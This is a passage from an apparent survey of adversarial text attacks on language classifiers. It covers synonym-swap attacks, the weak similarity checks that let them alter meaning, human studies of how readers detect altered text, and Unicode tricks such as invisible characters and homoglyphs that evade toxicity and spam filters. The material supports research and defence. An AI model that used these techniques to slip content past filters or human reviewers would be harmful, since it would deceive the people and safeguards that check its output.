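A simplified encoder shows why similarity scores stay high. Suppose it adds up the vectors of all the words in a text, and that these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If an attacker replaces k of the n words with completely unrelated ones, the cosine similarity between the old and new totals is

(n − k) / n.

Replacing one word gives a similarity of 0.90 in a ten-word sentence, 0.95 in a twenty-word sentence and 0.995 in a 200-word review. With a threshold of 0.95, an attacker could replace any ten words of the review with anything, possibly including the word that states the reviewer's verdict. Real encoders take word order and context into account, but their output still represents the whole text, most of which has not changed.

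This may be why removing the word threshold made TFAdjusted so successful on IMDB, where reviews average 215 words, and less so on MR, where they average 20. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the attack also succeeded on 82.7% of the MultiNLI examples, which average only 11 words.

TextFooler's 15-word window avoids some of the dilution. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested the window on news texts that TextFooler had attacked, replacing one to ten of the changed words with synonyms, antonyms, other forms of the same word, or random words. Even with random common words, the average similarity stayed above roughly 0.80. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms, and no threshold could separate good swaps from bad ones. Scores for the whole text were higher still. Chiang and Lee are not surprised, because most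 encoders are not trained to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words.

### Whether the swaps are synonyms

Chiang and Lee also checked the substitutes that attacks propose before any filtering. One attack, PWWS, takes synonyms from WordNet but ignores which sense of a word the text uses. In "I highly recommend it", the right synonym for "recommend" is "commend", but PWWS may also use "urge" or "advocate", which fit recommending a course of action. Of 26,600 words that PWWS replaced in news texts, about 20% received a synonym in the right sense and 75% one in a different sense. Most of the rest became another form of the same word.

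Morris's attack also takes synonyms from WordNet without choosing the sense that fits the context. If its swaps are like those of PWWS, many of his supposed first-order examples changed the meaning, and his comparison overstates the number of genuine classifier errors.

Other attacks replace a word with one of its neighbours in a vector space or with a word predicted by BERT. Chiang and Lee collected 30 candidates per word from each method and sorted them by their relation to the original word in WordNet.

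| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, other sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, with the word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, with the word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

About one in 30 candidates from the vector space that TextFooler uses was a listed synonym, usually for the wrong sense of the word. Chiang and Lee describe the words in the last column as mostly unrelated to the original, but they did not have people judge them. These figures probably understate the number of usable candidates, because WordNet may lack a substitute that readers would accept in context, and the program that assigned a sense to each word can err. The figures also describe the lists before filtering, so the quality of the final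 substitutions depends heavily on whether the constraints can remove the bad candidates.

Chiang and Lee measured how well a threshold on word similarity separates synonyms in the right sense from other kinds of word. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The threshold scored 0.980 against antonyms and at least 0.900 against random words, but only 0.627 against synonyms in the wrong sense. It scored 0.433 against other forms of the same word, because "recommends" tends to be closer to "recommend" than a true synonym is. Raising the threshold therefore favours changes of tense or number over synonyms.

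The grammar check in TFAdjusted may miss many errors. TFAdjusted's high word-similarity threshold favours swapping one form of a word for another, which often breaks the grammar. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs in each into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported only 0.97 errors per text. TFAdjusted rejects any text in which LanguageTool finds a new error, but readers could still find many in the texts it accepts.

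### Comparing attacks at equal strength

Xu and colleagues adjusted six attacks until each reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy to about the same level, then compared the quality of the texts, instead of fixing the constraints and comparing success rates. On Yelp reviews of up to 50 words, the accuracy levels were roughly 90%, 80% and 70%.

Quality generally fell as the attacks became stronger. For HotFlip, which here replaced whole words, the size of the drop depended heavily on the measure. When it reduced one classifier's accuracy from 92.5% to 75.3%, the overlap in words and phrases between its texts and the originals fell only from 92.6 to 80.0, on a scale where 100 means identical, but similarity measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder fell from 66.5 to 38.1. TextFooler kept a similarity of 84.1 at about the same accuracy. Three attacks that add noise to word vectors, then look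 up the nearest real word, did badly and often produced strings of unconnected words.

Xu and colleagues also asked crowd workers whether texts from the three best attacks were good paraphrases, read naturally and kept their sentiment. The encoder's scores generally matched the readers' judgements of how well each attack preserved content. The overlap score, BLEU, did not, since HotFlip scored well on it but produced poor paraphrases of short Yelp reviews. In their review of automatic measures, Morris and colleagues likewise note that, in general, metrics based on shared word sequences match human judgements less well than sentence encoders do. They cite Michel and colleagues, who tried standard translation metrics as a substitute for human judgements of meaning in 2019.

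The encoder did well in this experiment and badly in Chiang and Lee's, but the tasks were different. Xu and colleagues compared attacks whose texts differed greatly in quality, while Chiang and Lee tested whether a score could distinguish a good swap from a bad one within a single text. An encoder can rank attacks correctly on average and still accept an antonym as a substitute, and an attacker needs only one such mistake per text.

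The readers' labels matter most for the success rates. Xu and colleagues found that all three attacks achieved greater success by reversing the original sentiment, which is in effect "cheating". They also found that a BERT model trained to recognise acceptable sentences rated some strings of unconnected words as very acceptable, so they replaced it with a measure based on a language model's probabilities.

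### A language model as judge in 2026

An attack published in July 2026 still relies on the same kinds of automatic measure. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, study attackers who see only the model's chosen label and can send it few queries. Their program swaps synonyms at random positions and favours versions with a high quality score, which is a weighted sum:

0.25 × sentence similarity + 0.50 × reduction in changed words + 0.15 × grammar + 0.10 × fluency.

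The attack measures similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, checks grammar with LanguageTool, and measures fluency by perplexity under GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Perplexity is lower for more predictable text. Guo and colleagues then use the same three tools to evaluate the finished texts. Good results on these measures are partly to be expected, because the attack optimises them.

They therefore add GPT-4o, a much larger language model, as a judge. It labels each altered text and reports whether it fully understands the text, and they count how often its label matches the original label. They do not ask it how similar two texts are. In a separate test, ten volunteers label altered versions of 50 reviews from each of two datasets. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

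| Dataset | GPT-4o, unaltered texts | GPT-4o, altered texts | Volunteers, altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR film review sentences | 91.5% | 66.2% | 70.4% |
| AG-News | 89.4% | 87.4% | not tested |
| Yelp | 98.4% | 94.7% | not tested |
| IMDB film reviews | 93.3% | 91.9% | 90.6% |

GPT-4o is a more independent check than the encoder because the attack's search does not use it, but synonym swaps can fool it too. When it gives an altered review a new label, either the swaps changed the review's verdict or they fooled GPT-4o as they had fooled BERT. Another researcher could report the same 66.2% as GPT-4o's accuracy under an attack designed for a different model. Guo and colleagues attack a small version of GPT-4o and succeed on 71.7% of the MR reviews. Using a language model as the check is still circular, because someone has to establish when its labels are right.

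For LBA and the four rival attacks in the human test, the volunteers' average agreement with the original labels was within five percentage points of GPT-4o's on both datasets. This gives some support for using GPT-4o to judge sentiment, but the volunteers saw texts from attacks with a larger query budget, and similar averages can hide disagreements about individual texts.

Taking the human labels into account also lowers the attack's success rate. With the same budget as in the volunteers' test, LBA changed BERT's answer on 93.6% of the MR reviews, at an average encoder similarity of 0.87. If only 70.4% of those altered reviews keep their original label, the rate of genuine errors is about 66%. This estimate is probably somewhat low, because people also misread some unaltered reviews. Guo and colleagues do not report how often their volunteers did so.

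## Experiments with human readers

Researchers can ask readers which label a text deserves, whether it means the same as the original, or whether a computer has altered it. This choice affects the result as much as the threshold does in an automatic test. In two studies, readers gave the original label to 86% and 93% of the reviews that TextFooler had altered. Researchers in a third study asked about meaning and estimated that only about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks preserve it.

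### How people rate two identical texts

People's ratings contain errors, and researchers need to know how large these are before they blame a low score on an attack. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Meng and Wattenhofer, 2020) introduces an attack that replaces words with WordNet synonyms. Five crowd workers rated how similar each altered text was to its original, from 1 to 5. To measure the error in these ratings, Meng and Wattenhofer also had workers rate pairs of identical texts, which should have scored 5.

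| Dataset | Average length in words | Identical texts | Original and altered text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 258 | 4.13 | 3.40 | 0.73 |
| AG-News | 43 | 4.96 | 3.29 | 1.67 |

Compared with identical pairs, the news texts lost more than twice as much similarity as the film reviews. This fits the share of words the attack replaced, which was about 15% in a news text and 3% in a film review. Without the comparison to identical pairs, the attack seems to have changed both kinds of text by about the same amount. Meng and Wattenhofer think workers found it harder to tell whether two long reviews were identical.

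A fixed minimum rating is therefore harder to meet for long texts than for short ones. Morris and colleagues required an average of 4 on a question about meaning, worded differently from Meng and Wattenhofer's. On Meng and Wattenhofer's scale, two identical film reviews would barely reach 4.

Readers also suspect unaltered texts to some degree, so suspicion ratings for altered texts mean little without ratings for unaltered ones. The same workers rated how likely it was that a machine had replaced some of the words, again from 1 to 5. Unaltered film reviews averaged 2.59 and altered ones 3.14, while the news texts averaged 2.18 and 3.16.

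### Whether readers keep the original label

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested nine word-level attacks on 378 adults. They recruited 200 through Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform, and the rest through channels such as LinkedIn and university networks. The texts were reviews of up to 50 words from IMDB, Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes, and every altered version had already fooled a sentiment classifier.

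Each participant first saw five altered texts and five unrelated originals, mixed and shown one at a time. They labelled each text as positive or negative, judged its grammar and clarity, and then chose between "written by a human" and "computer-altered". Later they saw other altered texts beside their originals and rated how well the meaning was preserved on a scale from 1 to 4.

The attacks in the table fall into three types. Some replace words with ones that a language model predicts will fit the context. Evolutionary attacks work like the genetic attack, and greedy attacks choose one swap at a time.

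| Attack | Type | Original label | Suspected | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Language model | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | Language model | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| PSO | Evolutionary | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | Language model | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | Greedy | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA | Evolutionary | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | Greedy | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
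| Kuleshov | Greedy | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | Evolutionary | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| All altered texts | | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.11 |
| Originals | | 88.78% | 21.43% | |

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers mislabelled 28.14% of altered texts and 11.22% of the originals. They lead with the first figure, but the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points of it.

The average also hides large differences between attacks. For FGA, TextFooler, Kuleshov and IGA, the share of correct labels did not differ significantly from the share for the original texts. For BAE and CLARE, it was barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Both attacks use a language model to propose words, and a word can fit its context while reversing the label a reader would give the text.

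FGA is a faster version of the genetic attack that uses fixed synonym lists like those used for Jia and colleagues' certificates. Its 84.2% is some evidence that substitutions from such lists usually preserve the label, even when an attacker picks the words. It is weaker evidence about the many combinations of substitutions that fool no model, because the readers never saw those.

The share of altered words had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the right label, perhaps because one swapped adjective can reverse the verdict of a short review. A review that takes many swaps to fool the model may also have had an unusually clear verdict to begin with.

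### People who write the substitutions themselves

Automated attacks may choose poor synonyms because of flaws in the program, in which case a person should choose better ones. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowd workers to fool a sentiment classifier by replacing single words in IMDB reviews. The workers saw the model's new prediction after every change, and colours showed which words influenced it most. Workers had to make at least 15 attempts per review.

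The workers fooled the model on 86% of reviews when they could use any words, but on 48.8% of 170 reviews when they had to preserve the meaning and grammar. Academic researchers with experience in language technology did even worse. TextFooler fooled the model on 99.4% of the same reviews.

Mozes and colleagues then had other people rate the sentiment of each altered review from 1 to 5, with three or four ratings per text on average. They counted a mean rating below 3 as negative and one above 3 as positive.

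| Who altered the review | Fooled the model | Of those, kept the original sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% |
| Genetic attack, faster version | 38.2% | 86% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% |
| PSO | 100% | 82% |

Only about 28% of the reviews that people worked on produced genuine model errors (48.8% × 58%), compared with about 92% for TextFooler. Like an automatic search, the workers probably often changed the model's answer by changing the review's actual sentiment. Among their attempts that did not fool the model, 90% kept the original sentiment.

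People needed only 10.9 queries per successful example, while some of the programs needed thousands. Their texts also contained fewer grammatical errors than those produced by most of the programs. But in most comparisons, raters found them neither more nor less natural than the programs' texts.

All four attacks kept the label more often here than in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. The rates were 82% against 55.4% for BAE, 82% against 63.5% for PSO, 93% against 85.9% for TextFooler, and 86% against 84.2% for the faster genetic attack (FGA). Length may explain much of the gap. An IMDB review often runs to more than 200 words and repeats its verdict several times, so a reader can recover the verdict even if an attack reverses one statement of it. A review of 50 words or fewer has less room for this repetition. Averaging several people's ratings also removes some of the individual readers'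 mistakes.

### Keeping only the texts that readers agree on

A stricter approach is to discard altered texts whose label people dispute. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Adversarial GLUE*, a robustness test built from GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. The test's tasks include sentiment, entailment and the detection of duplicate questions. Five trained crowd workers labelled each altered text, which was kept only if at least four of them chose the original label.

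According to the paper's summary, around 90% of the adversarial examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators. That overstates what the annotators found, because a program had already removed 60% to 80% of the examples before anyone read them. It discarded word-level examples that changed more than 15% of the words, and any example that fooled one model but not two others, although whether a text fools other models doesn't affect what it means to a person.

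Of the texts that reached the annotators, 30% to 40% failed because too few people agreed on a label, and another 20% to 30% failed because the majority chose a different label. If we start with 100 altered texts and use the middle of each range, the program removes 70, annotators disagree too much on about 10 of the remaining 30, and they choose a different label for about 8, which leaves 12. More than half of the texts that people read therefore failed, which is a serious failure rate but well below 90%. Some unaltered texts would presumably also fail a rule that requires four out of five annotators to agree.

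Wang and colleagues also used Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement before the filtering. Kappa is 0 when annotators agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. It averaged 0.26 for sentiment and 0.11 for judging whether a sentence answers a question. For many of these texts, the annotators' labels do not establish a correct answer, so they cannot show that a model is wrong.

The remaining texts still caused many errors. ELECTRA, a language model that averaged 93.16 on the ordinary tasks, scored 41.69 on the finished test, and the best model in the comparison scored 60.86. The low scores are partly due to selection, since Wang and colleagues kept only the machine-made examples that several related models got wrong, and added difficult examples written by people. But the errors are largely genuine, because people agreed on the answers.

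### Meaning, one swap at a time

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked workers about meaning instead of labels. They collected word swaps from four attacks on news texts and Yelp reviews. For each attack, workers rated 100 word pairs on their own and another 100 swaps inside a short stretch of text, with the changed word highlighted. They rated how much they agreed that the change preserves the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

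| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Rated above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

A rating of 5 means "somewhat agree", so even TextFooler's swaps usually fell short of mild agreement. PWWS's ratings dropped the most when readers saw the context, which supports Chiang and Lee's finding that PWWS often picks a synonym for the wrong sense of a word.

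Hauser and colleagues estimated how many complete attacks preserve meaning. They required every swap in a text to have an average rating above 5, and treated the swaps as independent. If 24% of single swaps pass, then about 6% (0.24²) of texts with two swaps pass, and about 1.4% (0.24³) of texts with three. Averaging over the number of words each attack changes gave about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. Readers did not judge complete altered texts, so the paper's claim that 96% to 99% of attacks do not preserve meaning rests on this calculation.

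Hauser and colleagues consider the estimate generous to the attacks, because people are probably less likely to accept several changes than one. But it could be too harsh if acceptable swaps tend to occur together in the same texts, because more texts would then pass than the multiplication predicts. The threshold also matters, since a text with four perfect swaps and one rated 4.9 fails.

These results are compatible with the high rates of correct labels, because a review can lose much of its detail and still clearly recommend the film. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, the Kuleshov and PWWS attacks had the same average rating for preserved meaning, 2.09 out of 4, but readers gave the original label to 86.8% of the Kuleshov texts and 74.8% of the PWWS texts. Jin and colleagues claimed that TextFooler preserves both a text's content and the label people give it. For sentiment, the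 evidence supports the claim about labels much better than the claim about content.

The wording of the question explains part of the conflict with earlier, more favourable studies. Hauser and colleagues argue that workers asked whether two long documents are similar will tend to agree without checking the details. Many workers also misunderstood the researchers' own question in a test run, agreeing that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. The researchers then added a note with an example clarifying that the question was about meaning, and rejected workers who gave strange answers to such test pairs.

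Hauser and colleagues also traced some of TextFooler's success to which versions of a text its sentence encoder compares, which Jin and colleagues' paper leaves unclear. In the code that Hauser's team used, the encoder compares each new version with the previous one. When they made it compare every version with the original at the same threshold, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news texts and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

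### Suspicion as a yes-or-no answer

A reader who sees only the altered text cannot judge whether its meaning has changed, but may still find it odd. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that participants judged 60.33% of altered texts to be computer-altered, compared with 21.43% of originals. Participants suspected texts from all nine attacks much more often than originals, including texts from the four attacks that preserved labels.

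Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they found "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they found "very clear". The second figure is close to the rate for originals, so a clear altered text seems to attract little more suspicion than an original. However, the same person gave both answers about each text, and someone who finds a review confusing may blame a computer for it. Texts with more altered words were less clear and were suspected more often.

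Participants with professional proficiency in English suspected 64.6% of altered texts, compared with 57.0% for native and bilingual speakers and 54.8% for people with limited proficiency. Dyrmishi and colleagues interpret this as better detection, but the professional group may just have been more suspicious of all texts. Only comparing how often each group suspected the original texts could rule that out. Proficiency did not significantly affect the sentiment labels.

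Participants who suspected that a program had altered a text then selected the words they thought it had changed, and they found 45.28% of the changed words. For a separate set of altered texts, the researchers told participants how many words had changed, and participants found 52.38% of them.

Random picking gives a baseline for these rates too. If a program has changed n of a text's N words, someone who picks n words at random will find n/N of the changed words on average. Judging by the number of texts in each size group, a little under a quarter of the words in the second set had changed, so random picking would have found about that share of them. Readers did about twice as well but still missed nearly half. The 45.28% also covers only the texts that participants already suspected. They selected no words in the roughly 40% of altered texts that they took for genuine.

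### Suspicion on a five-point scale

Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a scale from 1 ("very confident" that a human wrote the text and no computer altered it) to 5 ("very confident" that a computer altered it). The texts were single-sentence film reviews in five versions: the original and the outputs of TextFooler, BAE, the faster genetic attack and an attack by Pruthi and colleagues that introduces typing errors. The researchers report 3,715 judgements, with main results covering 3,015 texts.

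The share of altered texts that count as suspicious depends on the cutoff score. Crowd workers suspected 27% of altered texts if only scores of 4 and 5 count as suspicious, and 71% if every score except a confident 1 does.

| Texts | Average score | Scores 4 and 5 | Scores 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 2.05 | 17% | 61% |
| Genetic attack, faster version | 2.23 | 21% | 66% |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% | 65% |
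| Typing errors | 2.55 | 30% | 76% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% | 75% |
| All altered texts | 2.42 | 27% | 71% |

Tonni and colleagues call 27% "ridiculously low" and note that the second cut gives 69% for all texts, originals included, which is closer to the 60.3% that Dyrmishi and colleagues found for altered texts. But counting only scores of 4 and 5 is probably the better match for a yes-or-no answer, because its result for the originals alone is closer to those of other studies. Workers suspected 17% of unaltered reviews by that count and 61% by the second cut, compared with 21.43% in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study and 18.6% in Morris and colleagues'.

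Whatever cutoff is used to count a text as suspected, workers in the 2025 study suspected altered texts only about 10 percentage points more often than originals, compared with 39 points in the 2023 study. The 2025 texts were also more lightly edited, which should make the changes harder to spot. By one measure of word overlap, they shared roughly 88% to 94% of their words with the originals. In the 2023 study, Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included texts with up to 40% of their words changed, and the average was about a quarter.

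The two studies also rank two attacks in opposite order, so neither ranking is a fixed property of the attacks. In 2023, participants suspected TextFooler's texts more often than BAE's (61.5% to 50.6%). In 2025, BAE's texts had the highest average score of all, while TextFooler's did not differ significantly from the originals. Tonni and colleagues say they don't know why. Possible causes include the amount of editing and the questions about grammar and clarity that participants in the 2023 study answered before the one about suspicion.

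Workers also often disagreed about the same text. Three workers rated each of 315 texts, and all three chose the same score for only 43. Tonni and colleagues measure disagreement as the average distance of the three scores from their median. Scores of 1, 2 and 4, for example, have a median of 2, so their disagreement is (1 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1. The measure ranges from 0, for perfect agreement, to 1.33, and it averaged 0.61. Scores picked at random from the overall distribution would give about 0.70, so workers agreed only slightly more than chance would produce. Three native English speakers who rated 75 of the texts as a check agreed no more closely, with an average of 0.65.

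Because agreement is so low, suspicion scores reveal little about any single text, though they are somewhat informative about large groups of texts. The scores can still guide an attack to some extent. Tonni and colleagues trained a program to predict them and added its prediction to TextFooler as an extra constraint. Workers compared 23 pairs of texts and judged the version produced with the constraint more human in 18.

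Existing similarity measures barely correlate with readers' suspicion. Across 11 measures of overlap or similarity between original and altered texts, the strongest correlation was −0.138. But Hauser and colleagues found that readers were more likely to judge that a swap preserved meaning when its similarity score was higher. A constraint on similarity can therefore help to preserve meaning while doing almost nothing to reduce suspicion.

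Tonni and colleagues also tested whether knowing the proportion of altered texts affects the ratings. Four in five texts had been through an attack, but the main instructions omitted this. In a second survey of 750 texts, the researchers told workers that altered texts outnumbered real ones. The average score rose from 2.42 to 2.64 for altered texts and from 2.05 to 2.42 for originals. The originals remained the least suspicious group, and Tonni and colleagues conclude that the information makes little difference. But the gap between real and altered texts shrank from 0.37 to 0.22, and the new average for originals equaled the earlier average for altered texts.

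### Misspelt words

Misspellings affect readers differently from synonyms. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) found in *Raeding Wrods With Jubmled Lettres* that people can read sentences with jumbled letters, but more slowly than normal ones, especially when the first letters of words are out of place. A reader can therefore understand a misspelt text and still notice that something is wrong with it.

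Studies of attacks fit this pattern. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang and colleagues used TextBugger to produce misspellings. In all five tasks, annotators agreed more on the labels of TextBugger's texts than on those of TextFooler's. For film reviews, the agreement score before filtering was 0.50 for TextBugger and 0.20 for TextFooler. Yet crowd workers in a study by Tonni and colleagues found misspelt reviews more suspicious than TextFooler's, with an average suspicion score of 2.55 for the misspelt reviews and 2.24 for TextFooler's.

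An attacker may thus have to choose between a misspelling, which is easier to understand, and a synonym, which is harder to spot. The size of this trade-off is uncertain, because the two studies used different attacks to produce the misspellings. Tonni and colleagues told workers to expect changes to characters as well as words. Someone without that instruction might take "gaced" for a typo.

### What readers knew and what they read

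Most of these results come from reviews, where readers have only two labels to choose from and often several clues to the right one. Alterations may reduce readers' accuracy more on other tasks. When Meng and Wattenhofer had workers label their altered texts, accuracy fell from 92% to 90% on film reviews and from 90% to 81% on news topics. But their attack also replaced a share of the words about five times as large in the news texts, so the larger drop may not be due to the task.

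Dyrmishi and colleagues used English texts, and they point out that readers may react differently in languages with freer word order, or where a slight change of tone alters the meaning. They also expect grammar mistakes to matter more in formal writing, which rarely contains them, than in reviews.

None of the experiments measured how people react to text reworded by a current large language model. *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, a later blog post about the 2023 study, warns that fluent text from such models may seem far less suspicious. An attack that rewrites a whole sentence could avoid the awkward single words that helped readers detect many of the altered texts in the experiments.

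In both large studies of suspicion, the researchers told readers in advance that a program might have altered the text. People reading reviews to choose a restaurant get no such warning, and would presumably notice fewer alterations and suspect fewer unaltered reviews. To measure suspicion in ordinary reading, researchers would have to mix altered reviews with unaltered ones, give readers some other task, and ask only afterwards whether anything had seemed odd.

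## Edits that leave the displayed text the same

A reader who compares two texts can find any difference that appears on screen. But a computer stores text as numeric codes, and different codes can produce the same marks. An attacker who changes the codes but not the marks can exceed the standard used for images, because the two displays match exactly instead of differing by a few brightness levels.

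### Stored text and displayed text

To display a text, software reads the stored codes in order and looks up a drawing for each one in a font. Different codes can produce the same display, so nobody can be certain of the codes from the display alone. The Latin capital "A" and its Cyrillic counterpart, for instance, have separate codes, but most fonts draw them alike. Some codes have no drawing, and others tell the software in which direction to set the letters. A language model receives the codes, cut into tokens, instead of the drawings, so two texts that look the same to a reader can be different inputs to the model.

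Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, based a definition of imperceptible change on this gap. Write R(x) for the picture that software following the text standards produces from a string x. In the strict version of the definition, x′ is an imperceptible alteration of x if

x′ ≠ x and R(x′) = R(x).

They also allow a looser version, in which the pictures may differ if an average reader using common fonts would not notice. As an alternative to human judgement, they suggest limiting the pixel difference between the two pictures, which would apply the image definition to pictures of text.

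Under the strict definition of "imperceptible", the edited text looks exactly like the original, so its correct label stays the same. Researchers don't need crowd workers or a sentence encoder to check whether the meaning survived. Repeated edits also can't add up to a visible difference, because if A looks identical to B and B looks identical to C, then A looks identical to C. The same does not hold for similarity in meaning. Many researchers use "imperceptible" more loosely. Brucker's *Imperceptible Black-box Adversarial Perturbations*, for example, applies it to an attack that swaps synonyms.

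Edit distance does not measure whether a change is visible. Boucher and colleagues use one edit that inserts ten characters without affecting the display. A limit of five character edits would rule out that edit but allow the change from "now safe" to "not safe". They also give a procedure that produces 2^(n−1) identical-looking versions of a string with n characters, which is 524,288 versions for "The drug is now safe".

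### Four kinds of edit and their effect

Boucher and colleagues divide the edits into four classes:

- *Invisible characters* have a code but no drawing and take up no space.
- *Homoglyphs* are different characters that look the same or nearly the same, often from different alphabets.
- *Reorderings* store the letters in one order and instruct the software to display them in another.
- *Deletions* add characters along with an instruction that removes them from the display.

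*Fall of Giants* (2021), a preprint that appeared two months earlier, had already used invisible characters to attack language-processing systems.

Boucher and colleagues tested five open-source and three commercial models on translation, entailment, sentiment analysis, toxic comment detection and named-entity recognition. Their program chose edits using a model's output, without access to its parameters. It started with 32 random sets of edits and improved them over at most ten rounds, with up to five edits per text.

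In one example, the translation model correctly translated "And I think about my father" into French. After the program put one invisible character inside "about", the output mentioned "un bout de course", apparently because the model now read "bout", a French word for "end". With two invisible characters, one of them inside "father", the translation referred to body fat. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 100 to 19.3 with one edit, 12.4 with two and 0.9 with five.

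On toxic comments, three of the four classes of edit reduced the performance of IBM's detector by up to 75%. In three other tests, the attacker tried to make the model give a particular label, trying each possible label in turn.

| Task | Highest success rate with five edits | Success rate with no edits |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment (three labels) | 80.0% | 33% |
| Emotion in short texts (six labels) | 79.2% | 17% |
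| Recognising names (four labels) | 90.2% | not stated |

The right-hand column matters because one of the target labels is always the one the model would have given anyway. For emotion, the 17% is one label in six. Even allowing for this, the edits gave an attacker considerable control over the output.

Invisible characters had no effect on the models that detect toxic comments, emotion and names. Boucher and colleagues think these models probably discard such characters before processing the text, or were trained on text containing them. Every model was vulnerable to at least one of the other classes of edit. With a limit of ten edits, the attacks on an entailment model worked about as well as five earlier attacks that make visible changes, including TextBugger and PWWS.

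Edits that leave the displayed text the same are better evidence of model error than most synonym attacks, because readers don't have to judge whether "supremely dorky" still means "very cheesy". But these edits reveal less about how well a model handles language. The translation model failed on "about" because it received a broken word, and it might handle any rewording of the sentence well.

### Identical on which screen

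Whether two strings look identical depends on the font and the software as well as the strings. A font can display a visible mark for a normally invisible character, or draw a Cyrillic letter slightly differently from the Latin letter it resembles. Boucher and colleagues used a single font, GNU Unifont, to decide which characters count as invisible. Reorderings work in any font, but they require software that handles mixed writing directions in the standard way, and some programs treat certain instructions differently. Deletions are hard to spread through people who copy the text, because most systems leave the deleted characters out of the copy.

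An edit also has to survive delivery to the reader. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested spam filters with altered text messages, using only edits they had confirmed would survive real delivery to a phone. This excludes edits that work only when a researcher feeds text directly into a model.

Two texts that look identical on every screen are guaranteed to have the same correct answer only if that answer depends on what is displayed. For computer programs, it can depend on the underlying characters instead. Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, describes source code with reordered characters that seems to do one thing when a person reviews it but does another when the computer runs it. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) applies the same four classes of edit to code that GPT models read. If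 two files look identical but do different things, a model that describes them differently is right, even though a human reviewer would wrongly judge them the same.

### Removing the hidden differences

Because "looks identical" sorts strings into separate groups, a defender can convert every string in a group to one standard form before the model reads it. If N is the conversion and N(x′) = N(x), then

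f(N(x′)) = f(N(x)),

and no attack within the group can change the model's answer. This guarantee needs no interval bounds or random deletions. The same idea failed for synonyms, where Jia and colleagues found that linking similar words put "good" and "bad" in one group.

The most general way to convert a text is to draw it as a picture and have a program read the picture. Boucher and colleagues tried this on the altered sentences for the translation model. It stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of those that used homoglyphs. But the reading program sometimes misread ordinary text, which lowered the translation score on unaltered sentences by 6.2%. The test also favoured this method, because they had tuned the reading program to the font used in the pictures.

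Simpler conversions take less computation, but they can damage legitimate text. A program can strip out invisible characters, but some of these keep apart letters that would otherwise join, and removing them can change the displayed text in languages such as Persian. A program can also replace each homoglyph with its more common lookalike. Boucher and colleagues call building the full list of replacements a daunting task, given the size of Unicode, and a rule that turns Cyrillic letters into Latin ones would garble a Russian message.

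Training a model on altered texts is a weaker remedy. Salman and colleagues trained spam filters on some kinds of edit and tested them on others. The protection transferred almost completely to edits similar to those in training, but it was substantially weaker against homoglyphs.

Defining an imperceptible edit as one that leaves the displayed text the same works, but only for a narrow problem that developers can largely fix before the text reaches the model. The definition can't be used to decide whether "medicine" is close enough to "drug", because any two different wordings look different when displayed.

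### Characters that look similar but not identical

If an edit can change the displayed text even slightly, similarity becomes a matter of degree again. The Unicode Consortium publishes one list of characters that are meant to look the same and another of characters that people are likely to confuse. Compiling the second list requires deciding how much resemblance is enough.

Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, studied visible substitutions of this kind. Their program goes through a text and replaces each character, with a probability p, by one that resembles it. They drew the replacements from three sources:

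- *Accents.* Each letter has one replacement, the same letter with a mark above or below it.
- *Official names.* The replacement is any character whose Unicode description refers to the same letter, which allows more variety.
- *Pixels.* The program draws each character on a grid of 24 by 24 pixels and picks one whose 576 values are close to those of the original.

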